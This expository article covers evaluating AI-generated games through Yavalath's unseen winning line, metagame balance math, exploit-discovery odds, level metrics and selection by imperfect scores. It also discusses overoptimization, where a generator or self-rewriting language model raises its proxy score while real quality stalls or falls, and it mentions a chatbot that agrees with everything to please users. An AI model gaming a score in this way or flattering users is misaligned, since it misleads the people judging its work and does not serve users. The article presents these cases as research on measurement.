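# Evaluating AI-generated games and other interactive products whose quality appears only in mass use

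## Why some products can be judged only in use

Evaluating an AI-generated game means finding out whether it works, is fair to its players and is worth their time. The program that makes the game is the *generator*, and its output, whether a whole game, a single level or an app, is the *artifact*. Researchers have used algorithms to generate levels, maps and rules for decades, a practice called procedural content generation (PCG), and language models now write complete games from a short description. Anyone can check within minutes whether such a game starts and responds to its controls. Its fairness and appeal are harder to judge because they depend on what many people do with it over a long time.

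### A generated game with a winning line nobody saw

Yavalath is a two-player board game that Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, produced in November 2007. Players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board of 61 cells. A player who makes four in a row wins, but one who makes three in a row loses, unless the same move also makes four. Inventing such games is easy, Browne and Maire noted in *Evolutionary Game Design* (2010), but predicting which of them will interest people is harder. Ludi bred new rule sets from existing ones, and game-playing programs tested each one. A filter then removed those with serious flaws, which Browne put at about 98% of the total in a 2012 prize submission also titled *Evolutionary Game Design*. Ludi ranked the rest by criteria that had matched the scores of human players in earlier tests.

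The publisher Nestorgames began selling Yavalath in July 2009, and by August 2011 the users of BoardGameGeek, a large public database of board games, had ranked it 99th among 4,365 abstract games.

In 2011 Nestor Romeral Andrés, the publisher of Yavalath, pointed out that the player who moves first can always win. Browne's paper *Yavalath* (2011) gives the winning line. White builds a small triangle near the center of the board in three moves, and Black cannot block it in time because White's third piece determines which way the triangle points. White then makes a series of threats that each leave Black only one reply, and the last reply completes a row of three, which loses the game. To find this win, an exhaustive search would have had to look 13 moves ahead, through more than 10<sup>18</sup> moves, and Ludi's simple playing programs had no other way to recognize the pattern. People needed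 years, and hundreds or possibly thousands of games, to find it.

The flaw did little damage because the game had included a swap rule from its release. Everyone had assumed that the first player would have some advantage, so the rule lets Black take over White's position after White's first move. (Romeral Andrés, in Bitcoin Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, dates the discovery to 2012 and describes the swap rule as a later repair. Browne's chapter, which appeared in 2011, already contains the winning line.) Browne adds that if Ludi had detected the advantage, its filter would have thrown Yavalath out. A test sensitive enough to catch the flaw would therefore have discarded a game that one extra rule repairs and that players rated in the top 2.5% of its kind.

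### From rules to behavior to experience

*MDA* (Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek, 2004) provides three terms for describing what happened: mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. *Mechanics* are the components of a game at the level of data and algorithms: the board, the rules, the numbers. *Dynamics* are how those components behave while the game runs, as they act on the players' inputs and on each other's outputs. *Aesthetics* are the emotional responses that the makers want the player to have. Mechanics give rise to dynamics, which give rise to aesthetics. A designer works in that order, while a player starts with a mood or a feeling and only gradually makes out the patterns and the rules behind it.

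The mechanics of Yavalath fit into two sentences about rows of three and four. Neither mentions forcing moves, but in practice the game consists of them. White threatens a row of four, Black has to block, and the block may complete a row of three and lose. New players tend to be surprised when they see that they can make an opponent waste a turn, and again when they see that they can push the opponent into a losing cell. The game's flaw, a winning opening, is made of the same forcing moves. Someone reading the rules would have had trouble predicting either the pleasure or the flaw, though the same two rules produced both.

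Hunicke and colleagues use Monopoly as an example. Its rules let rich players charge poor ones more and more, so the gap widens until only one or two players still care how the game ends. A designer could tax the leader or subsidize the players who are behind. But if the tax takes complicated arithmetic, players may lose track of how they stand and lose interest for that reason instead, so the designer has to try the change, watch people play and adjust.

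A designer or generator therefore controls the mechanics directly, but what follows from them only indirectly. Some dynamics can be calculated. For example, the odds of two dice give the average time a player takes to get around the Monopoly board. For the rest, Hunicke and colleagues note that, unlike with books, music or films, nobody yet knows what events will occur in a game when its makers finish it.

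Each step of the chain can fail while the one before it looks fine. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example from the step between rules and behavior. Aguilar Martín had language models write the rules of small board games as code, and accepted the code if it matched the real game perfectly on a sample of randomly played matches. One game had a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of random matches but about half of those played competently. Code without that rule could pass the check with a perfect score, because random moves seldom lead to the positions that a capable player steers toward. A planning program that used a hand-built equivalent of this incomplete code won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% in an even contest. Aguilar Martín could check the code against a correct version of the game, but the maker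 of a new game has no such version.

*Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games* (Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a game can produce the intended behavior without clearly giving players the intended experience. Its generator made simple fighting games and searched for ones with plenty of hits and an even spread of damage between the two characters. Playing in pairs, 24 people then tried six games, three that the search had optimized and three with random settings. On the generator's own score, minus its timing terms, the optimized games reached 65 to 146 when people played them and the random ones 12 to 21, so the search had produced the intended behavior. Yet players' ratings of the two groups differed reliably only in ease of control, not in balance or enjoyment. So small a study could have missed a modest difference, and players did find one of the optimized games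 notably balanced. They also found one of the random games balanced, though extremely hard to control.

### Four qualities and what reveals each

Many defects appear as soon as somebody plays. *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that build games, lists unresponsive controls, inactive enemies and objectives that the player cannot reach. Studios find such faults through *playtests*, sessions in which people, or programs that replace them (*simulated players*), play a game so that its makers can learn how it works. One attentive tester may be enough to find a dead button but is not enough to judge four other qualities, which have different requirements.

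**Exploits** come to light when many people search. An exploit is a way of playing that the rules or code permit, that the makers did not intend and that defeats the game's purpose. It can be present from the first day and do no harm until somebody finds it, which depends on how many people look, how hard and for how long (the next section gives the odds). Even a proven winning strategy need not spoil a game if nobody knows the moves. John Nash proved that the first player can always win at the connection game Hex, but the proof does not give the winning moves, and as of *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) nobody had worked them out for the original 11-by-11 board. Yavalath would be worse off without its swap rule, because its winning line is short enough to memorize.

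**Balance** means that no option, side or strategy is so strong that it crowds out the others. It depends on the *metagame*, the mix of strategies in use across the player population, which shifts as players respond to one another. On *Game Arena* (2026), a competition platform for language models, one plan soon dominated the standard version of Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the killers among them. The Seer, a villager who can learn who the killers are, announced the role at once, and the Doctor protected the Seer every night. This left little room for the persuasion and deception that the game was there to test. The organizers changed four rules, including the Doctor's right to protect the same player two nights running, and compared versions over 500 games each. They note that win rates vary with the model and the strategies in play, so a balance figure describes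 the rules and the players together.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In *Learning to Play 7 Wonders Duel Without Human Supervision* (2024), a program learned a published card game by playing against itself, and it needed about 100,000 games to discover that collecting science symbols is a viable way to win. In a balance report written after 50,000 games, that strategy would have looked nearly worthless.

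Fun is a matter of people's experience, and a few people can describe their own but cannot speak for people unlike themselves. Hunicke and colleagues replace the word with a list of eight pleasures, among them challenge, fellowship, discovery and make-believe, and state that there is no formula for which mixture will work. The judgment also has to come after play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of the field by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses an experiment in which people rated how much fun a game would be before they had tried it. Such ratings measure expected appeal, which can help a studio choose among ideas but cannot show that anyone enjoyed the result. It also matters who judges. In *A Game in a Day*, Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues describe using AI tools at a research seminar to make four playable games, each within a few hours. They were the only judges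 of the games, which they were surprised to find "good enough".

**Lasting value or harm** takes time to appear, and adding more testers at once doesn't make it appear sooner. Browne recounts that Ludi and the human playtesters both ranked Ndengrod first among Ludi's games, but Yavalath became the publisher's flagship and led other designers to invent at least six related games. People had moved Ndengrod from the board Ludi gave it to Yavalath's board so that the two games could share a box, and it became clear only years later that Ndengrod played better on its original board. Harm can be just as slow to appear, because a player who will come to regret the hours or money spent looks much like a delighted player in the first week.

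### A verdict before the evidence

The supervision problem is that whoever trains a generator, or approves what it makes, has to decide before most of this evidence exists. In training, the generator repeatedly produces an artifact, receives a score and changes so that high-scoring artifacts become more likely. Each score has to arrive within minutes or hours, but Yavalath's winning line went undiscovered for more than three years. A release decision is made only once per artifact, but the best evidence for it is *telemetry*, the automatic record of what players do in a released or test version. Telemetry from a large public begins only after the decision, so users are exposed to any flaws before they are discovered.

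The volume of generated games makes this harder. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that generators already produce candidate games faster than anyone can play them. Even a short human playtest of every game is therefore impossible during training.

Developers fill the gap with a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the quality they care about. Ludi's ranking criteria were a proxy, and so are the scores of current benchmarks. *Spec2Game* (2026), which tests whether language models can build games from detailed specifications, grades the visuals, the feedback and whether players can see enough on screen to choose their actions. Its grade for user-facing quality explicitly excludes fun, novelty and difficulty. *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026) examines the scoring in *GameCraft-Bench* and a similar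 benchmark, and concludes that separate evidence is needed to show whether people prefer the higher-scoring games. It also reports a case in which recordings of play from an older version of a game did not reach a relevant part of the refined version, so a score based on such recordings depends on which plays the evaluator saw.

A proxy that works well for a single inspection can fail as a training target because of *overoptimization*, in which the generator keeps raising the score while quality stalls or falls. When an automated judge supplies the score, Luo and colleagues propose testing whether the improvement from training holds up in play scenarios the system has not met, in independent checks by the game engine, and in human review. Developers who use the same judge for training and for the final grade cannot tell whether the product has improved or only its score.

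### Beyond games

Online marketplaces, social apps and chatbots have the same structure. The operator of a marketplace writes the rules for fees, rankings and reviews, but buyers and sellers decide how to respond to them. In a trial with thirty friendly testers, nobody fakes reviews because there is nothing to gain. A social app with a few hundred test users gives little idea of how rumors or harassment would spread among millions. A chatbot that agrees with everything may please people in every conversation, but evaluators can't tell whether a year of such conversations has served those people well until the year is over.

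Games are the best documented of these cases because their rules are explicit, matches end, usually with a result, and the software can log every input. Players like to publish the tricks they find, and studios announce the changes they make in response. Researchers have also been testing generated games on people since well before language models could write them. In a symmetrical two-player game, an evaluator can compare each side's win rate with one half, but there is no equivalent number for a marketplace or a chatbot.

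## What mathematics says about small tests and large populations

Three short calculations show how much a small test can reveal about a product that many people will use. They cover the chance of finding an exploit, the mix of strategies that players settle into, and the quality of a candidate chosen for its high score. All three rest on assumptions that often don't hold for real players and scores.

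### The odds of finding an exploit

Suppose that each player has the same small chance p of stumbling on a certain exploit, independently of everyone else. One player misses it with probability 1 − p, and n players all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If one player in 10,000 finds an exploit, a test with 50 players has a 0.5% chance of finding it. The test would need about 6,900 players for an even chance and about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Among a million players, about 100 will find the exploit on their own. If one of them posts it online, the number of people who use it then depends on how fast word spreads rather than on the one-in-10,000 rate.

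If fifty testers find nothing, the *rule of three* gives the highest rate at which a problem could still plausibly occur. If each tester has probability p of finding a problem, the chance that all n testers miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance is 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For fifty testers the limit is 3/50, or 6%. At that rate, 60,000 of a million players would find an exploit. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a studio would need 30,000 testers who all found nothing.

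The 6% ceiling is a poor estimate of the actual risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for starting from everything already known about the event, because deliberately cautious bounds can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose a studio thought before the test that there was a 50% chance its game had an exploit that one in 10,000 players would find. After fifty clean results it should still put that chance at 49.9%, because fifty testers would almost certainly miss such an exploit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that these bounds become even more pessimistic when people combine several of them. If the studio looks for ten kinds of exploit, finds none and adds up ten ceilings of 6%, it gets 60%. The ceiling for all ten together is still 6%, because none of the fifty testers found an exploit of any kind.

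Real players differ in skill, but the formula still holds if testers are drawn at random from the population, with p as the average chance of finding the exploit. But studios seldom choose testers at random. Suppose that one player in 1,000 is an expert with a 10% chance of finding the exploit, and that nobody else can find it. The average is again one in 10,000, so the chance that at least one of fifty testers finds it is 0.5% if they are chosen at random and 99.5% if they are all experts. Skilled testers make a small test much better at finding exploits that take skill, though they may do worse than beginners at finding those that start with a move no expert would make.

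Players also copy each other. Fifty testers who come as ten groups of five friends, with each group playing alike, provide about as much information as ten independent testers. If none of the ten groups finds a problem, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Copying also slows discovery after release. If 99% of a million players follow published guides, only 10,000 are exploring, and the chance that any of them finds the one-in-10,000 exploit falls to 63%.

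The formula describes blind attempts, but a determined searcher learns from each one. Suppose an exploit takes six steps in the right order, with ten options at each step. A blind guess succeeds once in a million tries, but a player who can see after each step whether it worked needs at most 60. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a program that changed a passage bit by bit to raise its score from a language model. The result was text that an ordinary chatbot would produce by chance about once in 10<sup>582</sup> tries. That text scored only modestly above average, so finding a rare output does not guarantee finding a serious flaw. Programs that search games for exploits, which a later section covers, have the same advantage over chance.

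### Three strategies in a circle

A game might have three strategies, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) treats such a table of win rates as a game in which each player chooses a strategy and the payoff is the chance of winning. A *Nash equilibrium* is a mix of strategies from which no player gains by switching. *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game* notes that a cycle of three strategies always has exactly one equilibrium, and in this example each strategy makes up a third of the mix.

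Now suppose the designer strengthens A so that it beats B 80% of the time, and leaves the other two match-ups alone. A strategy's win rate is the average of its win rates against each opponent, weighted by how often it meets that opponent. If shares a, b and c of players choose A, B and C, strategy A wins 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4c of its games. Setting this and the corresponding expressions for B and C equal to one half gives the new equilibrium.

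| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players before the change | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Win rate just after the change, with the old shares | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| Share at the new equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Win rate at the new equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Strengthening A has made C the most common strategy. Players first take up A because it wins 57% of its games just after the change. B then declines, which leaves A with fewer opponents it can beat, and C spreads because it still beats A. In any circle like this one, each strategy's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. A's win rate against B is now 30 points above 50%, compared with 10 points for the winner in the other match-ups, so C is three times as common as A or B. If a designer tried to correct this by weakening C against A, from 60% to 55%, C's share would rise further, to 67%, and B's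 would fall.

The 57% was correct for the population measured, but that population changed once players reacted. Results for single match-ups carry over better to a new population, but they depend on how well people play each side, and they leave out strategies that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a fourth strategy would beat C 60% of the time and win 45% of its games against A and B. In the old population it would win exactly half its games and attract little interest. In the new one it would win 54%. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (2024) describes players continually inventing answers to the current metagame, so it evaluates a proposed change by the metagame that the change would produce. Some of this change in strategies is welcome. *Different Forms of Imbalance in Strongly Playable Discrete Games I* (2025) argues that a metagame can be uneven and still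 keep every strategy in play, and that the unevenness encourages players to build new strategies against the leading one.

The example also shows that "balanced" has several meanings. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (2019), a paper on a digital card game, lists three possible measures: every match-up is close to 50%, every strategy wins about half its games against the field, or all strategies have similar shares. After the change to A, the game meets only the second. Two games can score perfectly on both win rates and shares and still differ in how many specific counters players have to learn, as *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games* (2024) shows with two variants of rock-paper-scissors. In another example from that paper, everyone at equilibrium picks the same best team, although one of the excluded teams wins 49.1% of its games against that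 team. A tester would need roughly 13,000 games to distinguish 49.1% from 50%.

Small samples make predicted shares very unreliable. With fifty games per match-up, the typical error in a win rate is about 7 percentage points. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A test could easily measure these rates as 53%, 60% and 67%. A designer using those figures would predict shares of 33% for A, 57% for B and 10% for C, although the true shares are a third each.

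Real populations may also differ from the equilibrium. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) calculated one for 14 decks that made up 69.5% of the field in a competitive trading card game. Only one mix is an equilibrium when both players use it, and it leaves out the Dragapult deck. But if players care most about finishing a tournament with no more than two losses, the balance shifts toward decks with steady, modest win rates. According to *Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics*, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss are on the boundary between stable and unstable, so a population that copies its winners can keep circling the equilibrium without settling there.

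### Choosing the best of many by an imperfect score

A developer with more generated games than anyone can play may give each an automated score and keep the top one. Suppose scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them is r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. If a game scores x standard deviations above average, its quality is expected to be r times x standard deviations above average. The expected gain in quality over an average game from keeping the top scorer of N is therefore r times the expected top score, with both measured in standard deviations above average.

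Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for that top score, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)<sup>4</sup>, which gives 3.24 standard deviations for 1,000 candidates. Choosing by a score that correlated perfectly with quality would gain all 3.24. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is 0.65, little more than the 0.56 that a perfect judge would gain by choosing the better of two games. Doubling the correlation to 0.4 would raise the gain to 1.30 with the original thousand candidates, while generating a thousand times as many candidates at the original correlation would raise it only to 0.97.

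The winner also looks much better than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) defines the *reliability* of a score as the share of its variance that comes from true quality. When errors are independent of quality, this equals r squared, or 4% in the example, so 96% of the winner's lead over the average score is error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured it in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a small test. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test than on 600 fresh questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

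### When rare errors decide the winner

In the normal model, the winner is overrated, but adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality. That guarantee can fail when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score then usually comes from a very large error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates above a cutoff falls back to the overall average as the cutoff rises, so the gain from selection disappears. If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, expected quality keeps rising with the cutoff, provided that quality has no upper limit.

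*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a generator that produces good outputs 49% of the time, mediocre ones 49% of the time and bad ones 2% of the time. Good outputs have a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and mediocre ones have a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. Bad outputs have a quality of only 0.4, but a quirk of the scoring gives them the highest score, 0.64. Taking the top scorer among four outputs raises expected quality from 0.74 to 0.84. But a bad output is selected whenever the candidates include one, and the chance that N candidates do is 1 − 0.98<sup>N</sup>, the same formula as for players and exploits. With 19 candidates, selection is already worse than picking at random. With 100, expected quality is 0.47.

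In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated how scoring errors affect the quality of the top-scoring candidate as the number of candidates grows, assuming that quality has an upper limit and errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving toward the maximum. With somewhat heavier (exponential) tails it reaches a plateau, and with still heavier tails it falls back to the average. In the heavy-tailed case, with half of all answers correct, the best number of candidates was between 5 and 24, depending on how heavy the tails were. They then examined 65 combinations of a scoring model and a task. In six of these, all involving writing code, the highest-scoring answers were correct less often than average. With one scoring model, choosing from 32 programs instead of 2 lowered the share of chosen programs that were correct by 6 percentage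 points. Generated games are also code, but the tasks in this study had checkable answers.

The assumption that errors are independent of quality is doubtful. Gui and colleagues show that if an automated judge gives its most erratic scores to the worst games, selecting by score can be worse than chance, even when the errors are normally distributed. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low quality, and the expected quality of the selected candidates falls toward its minimum as their scores rise. Gui and colleagues also prove that a trial with fewer candidates cannot rule out a later fall in quality, however many candidates it includes and even if quality is still improving when it ends.

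### From Goodhart's law to measured curves

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing British monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. The law does not predict how soon the measure will fail or how much damage will follow.

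Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured both for *reward models*, which learn from comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model's judgments instead. Smaller models trained on those judgments served as proxies. The researchers then optimized answers against each proxy, either by keeping the one it scored highest out of n or by training the language model that wrote them. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose and then fell.

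For best-of-n selection, the score from the large model followed the formula d(α − βd). The distance d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model originally produced. Its square is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 candidates and 3.2 for 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and would be gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also point out that independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, so either the errors had another shape or some other mechanism was at work. (A later section, on AI agents as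 testers, covers a measured case of a rising score and falling quality.)

The achievable gain depends on how much the proxy has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or d<sup>2</sup>, whichever is smaller. They tested the effect of the number of comparisons by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model in place of people. The formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. Over that 500-fold increase in data, the square root of the logarithm grows by only about 40%. In their model, the number of candidates worth generating rises roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, so a developer who generates ten times as many games needs about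 ten times as many judgments to make use of them.

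## Measurements taken from the artifact itself

A developer gains more from choosing among many candidates when the score used to compare them correlates more closely with quality. The easiest scores to obtain come from the artifact itself. A program reads the file that describes a level and counts or measures what is in it, so nobody has to play. Most of this work concerns platform games such as Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps from left to right.

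### Can anyone finish the level?

The most basic check is whether a route exists from the start of a level to its exit. Researchers often use A*, an algorithm that searches for the route to a goal whose moves have the lowest total weight. That route can supply further measurements, such as how many jumps a level requires. To measure this, *Understanding Mario* (Summerville, Mariño and colleagues, 2017) gave a jump a weight of two and any other move a weight of one, so the search chose jumps only where running would not work.

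Some generators make a playability check unnecessary. *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator* (Smith and Whitehead, 2010) describes Launchpad, which generates platform-game levels using a model of how the player moves, and this guarantees that every level is playable. A playable level may still be boring or demand timing that few people can manage.

### Linearity and leniency, worked on one level

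Smith and Whitehead introduced two measures that later researchers adopted widely. *Linearity* describes a level's profile. A program takes the midpoint of each platform, fits a straight line through the midpoints by linear regression, and averages the vertical distances from the line:

linearity = (|y<sub>1</sub> − ŷ<sub>1</sub>| + … + |y<sub>n</sub> − ŷ<sub>n</sub>|) / n

Here y is a platform's height, ŷ is the height of the line at that point, and n is the number of platforms. For example, an invented level might have five evenly spaced platforms.

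| Platform | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in blocks | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Height of the fitted line | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average distance is 0.8 blocks. Researchers then rescale the results to run from 0 to 1, where 0 is the most linear in the original version. A flat corridor and a steady staircase both score 0, although they look and play differently.

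*Leniency* describes how forgiving a level is, although a higher score means a less forgiving level. Smith and Whitehead gave each gap, enemy or fall a score of 1, each spring or stomper (a crushing trap) 0.5, each moving platform −0.5, and each jump without a gap −1. If the player of the invented level crosses a gap two blocks wide, jumps up a step, takes a spring, crosses a gap four blocks wide and meets an enemy, the scores are 1, −1, 0.5, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. Smith and Whitehead's published values run from −1 to 1, which is consistent with averaging.

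Mariño, Reis and Lelis (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Evaluation Metrics of Procedurally Generated Mario Levels*, used a later version of leniency. A power-up (an item that helps the player) counts 1, a gap or cannon −0.5, and an enemy −1, and the program subtracts the average gap width from the total. If the invented level also has one power-up, its leniency is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 − 3 = −4, and gap width contributes −3 of that. A higher score in this version means a more forgiving level, but Summerville and colleagues reversed the direction again, so anyone comparing figures from different papers has to check the sign first. Mariño and colleagues also rescaled their scores against the other levels in their study, so a 0.5 there isn't comparable to a 0.5 elsewhere.

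Moving the enemy to where the player lands after the wide gap would make the level harder without changing either version of leniency. Difficulty depends on the order of the obstacles, which is partly why Smith and Whitehead hesitated to call their measure "difficulty".

*Evolving Levels for Super Mario Bros Using Grammatical Evolution* (Shaker, Nicolau and colleagues, 2012) added *density*, the average number of hills stacked at the same horizontal position. If one hill spans all ten columns of a level and a second sits on top of five of them, the density is 1.5.

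### Measuring variety

A generator that makes the same good level every time is of little use, so researchers also measure how much its levels differ. The simplest method, Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two levels have different cells. If one level is a copy of the other with an extra column inserted at the start, everything after that column shifts, and the two may appear to differ almost everywhere. Edit distance avoids this by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one level into the other. Compression distance uses a program such as gzip, which shortens files by exploiting repetition. If two levels are alike, a compressed file containing both is only slightly larger than a compressed file containing one.

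These numbers don't measure whether players notice the differences. The designer Kate Compton calls the risk that they won't the thousand bowls of oatmeal problem, because every bowl is technically unique but people see them all as the same. The usual example is No Man's Sky, a space game with 18 quintillion possible planets that look more alike than their mathematical differences suggest.

Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Not All the Same* that they knew of no earlier study that had tested similarity measures for games against human judgment. They showed 456 people a level from Candy Crush Saga or The Legend of Zelda and asked which of two others resembled it more. They used the answers to build a map in which levels that people find similar lie close together, and compared it with 12 versions of the automatic measures. Even a measure that matches people's judgments of similarity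 would not show whether players enjoy more variety. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 papers in *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* and left the link between measured diversity and players' experience to future research.

### Mapping what a generator can make

Looking at a few sample levels says little about a generator that can make millions, especially if its developer picked the samples. Smith and Whitehead therefore proposed *expressive range analysis*, which has four steps:

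1. Choose measures that describe whole levels, such as linearity and leniency. They should differ from the settings that control the generator.
2. Generate a large number of levels and score each one.
3. Draw a chart with one measure on each axis, and color each area by the number of levels that fall there.
4. Change the generator's settings, repeat the process and compare the charts.

Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis explain in *Evaluating content generators* that a generator with a difficulty setting will produce a range of difficulties, so plotting difficulty only confirms that the setting works. To decide how many levels are enough, they suggest generating more until the chart stops changing.

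Smith and Whitehead charted 10,000 levels generated by Launchpad and found far more linear ones than they had expected. They traced the bias to a late change that gave levels recognizable patterns by making Launchpad slightly more likely to reuse a component it had already used. Several upward jumps in a row then formed a straight slope. They write that without the chart they would never have realized such a small change had such wide effects. The rhythm setting also affected the variety of levels, which was widest with evenly spaced beats.

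Empty areas of the chart suggest what a generator cannot make, but it may just make those levels rarely. By the rule of three, a type of level missing from 10,000 random samples could still make up 0.03% of the output, or 300 levels in a million. Other limits don't appear on the chart at all. For example, Launchpad cannot make levels in which the player chooses between paths or turns back, and measuring linearity and leniency would not reveal that.

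The method describes a generator's output but doesn't measure its quality, because one generator could fill the whole chart with dull levels while another fills one corner with excellent ones. But *The Right Variety* (2023) notes that researchers often use these charts to compare generators by how widely their levels spread, and often regard more variety as better in itself. How much a wide spread means depends on the axes, and *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) adds that levels in different parts of the chart should also seem different to players. The charts are more convincing when there is a target to compare them with. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) mentions a designer who adjusted a game's mechanics until its chart matched his goals, and researchers who checked whether generated levels had the same distribution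 as human-made ones.

### How researchers evaluate level generators

*On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) surveys 86 papers from about five years of research, each of which introduced a new level generator. The most common way to gather data, used in 37 papers, was to calculate it directly from the level. Researchers gathered data from human players in 27 papers. They scored levels with a formula for quality in 33 papers, and used a previously validated questionnaire in only eight. These categories overlap, and the counts include papers that used a method badly.

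Only 11 papers compared the new generator with one from earlier research. Most comparisons were internal, for example between two settings of the same system. In 47 papers, researchers tested the generator on their own game or level format, which makes it hard for others to compare results. Withington and colleagues suspect that some papers include numbers mainly because readers expect a results section. They consider a single quality score partial at best and misleading at worst, and think a well-discussed sample of levels is often more informative. They also recommend that conferences accept descriptions of new generators with little or no quantitative evaluation.

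### Do the scores agree with players?

Mariño and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison between players' opinions and the four common measures (linearity, leniency, density and compression distance). Each of 37 volunteers played one Mario level from each of four generators, 148 levels in all, and rated every level they played on seven-point scales for enjoyment, appearance and difficulty. None of the measures correlated with enjoyment. Leniency correlated with difficulty at only 0.20, and linearity with appearance at 0.18.

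Two of the generators had nearly identical averages on all four measures, yet players clearly preferred one. Both assembled levels from short segments that people had already rated for difficulty. The preferred generator arranged the segments so that difficulty rose and then fell, while the other let it vary at random. Leniency and density add up or average what is in a level, so the order of the segments does not affect them.

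The result for difficulty is less informative because Mariño and colleagues had adjusted the generators to produce levels of similar difficulty, to make the comparison of enjoyment fair. When difficulty varies little, no measure can correlate with it strongly.

Summerville and colleagues got much better results two years later. They used 2,715 ratings of 1,437 levels, each about a tenth as long as a normal Mario level, and tested 89 measures. The number of enemies was the best predictor of both difficulty and enjoyment. Two of the volunteers had rated 453 of the same levels, so their ratings can be compared to see how much people agree.

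| Correlation with players' ratings | Difficulty | Enjoyment | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measure in Mariño and colleagues | 0.20 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Best measure in Summerville and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| One volunteer's ratings with another's | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Summerville and colleagues treat the correlation between the two volunteers' ratings as an approximate upper limit on how well any measure can correlate with ratings. For enjoyment, that correlation is 0.45, and the enemy count nearly reaches it. The true limit is probably higher. If each rating combines a shared opinion with personal differences, a measure that captured the shared opinion perfectly would correlate with one person's enjoyment ratings at the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67. For appearance, the limit would be 0.62, far above the 0.23 that the best measure achieved.

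The 2017 results show that the pessimistic 2015 findings were partly due to the levels tested. Leniency, calculated with the same object weights, correlated with difficulty at 0.20 in the earlier study and 0.53 in the later one. All the later levels came from one generator, and the researchers who collected the ratings had deliberately varied its difficulty setting, which controls the number of enemies. Summerville and colleagues acknowledge that enemies may be the main source of difficulty in that generator's levels. A count of enemies could predict difficulty much less accurately for levels that are hard because of wide gaps or awkward platforms.

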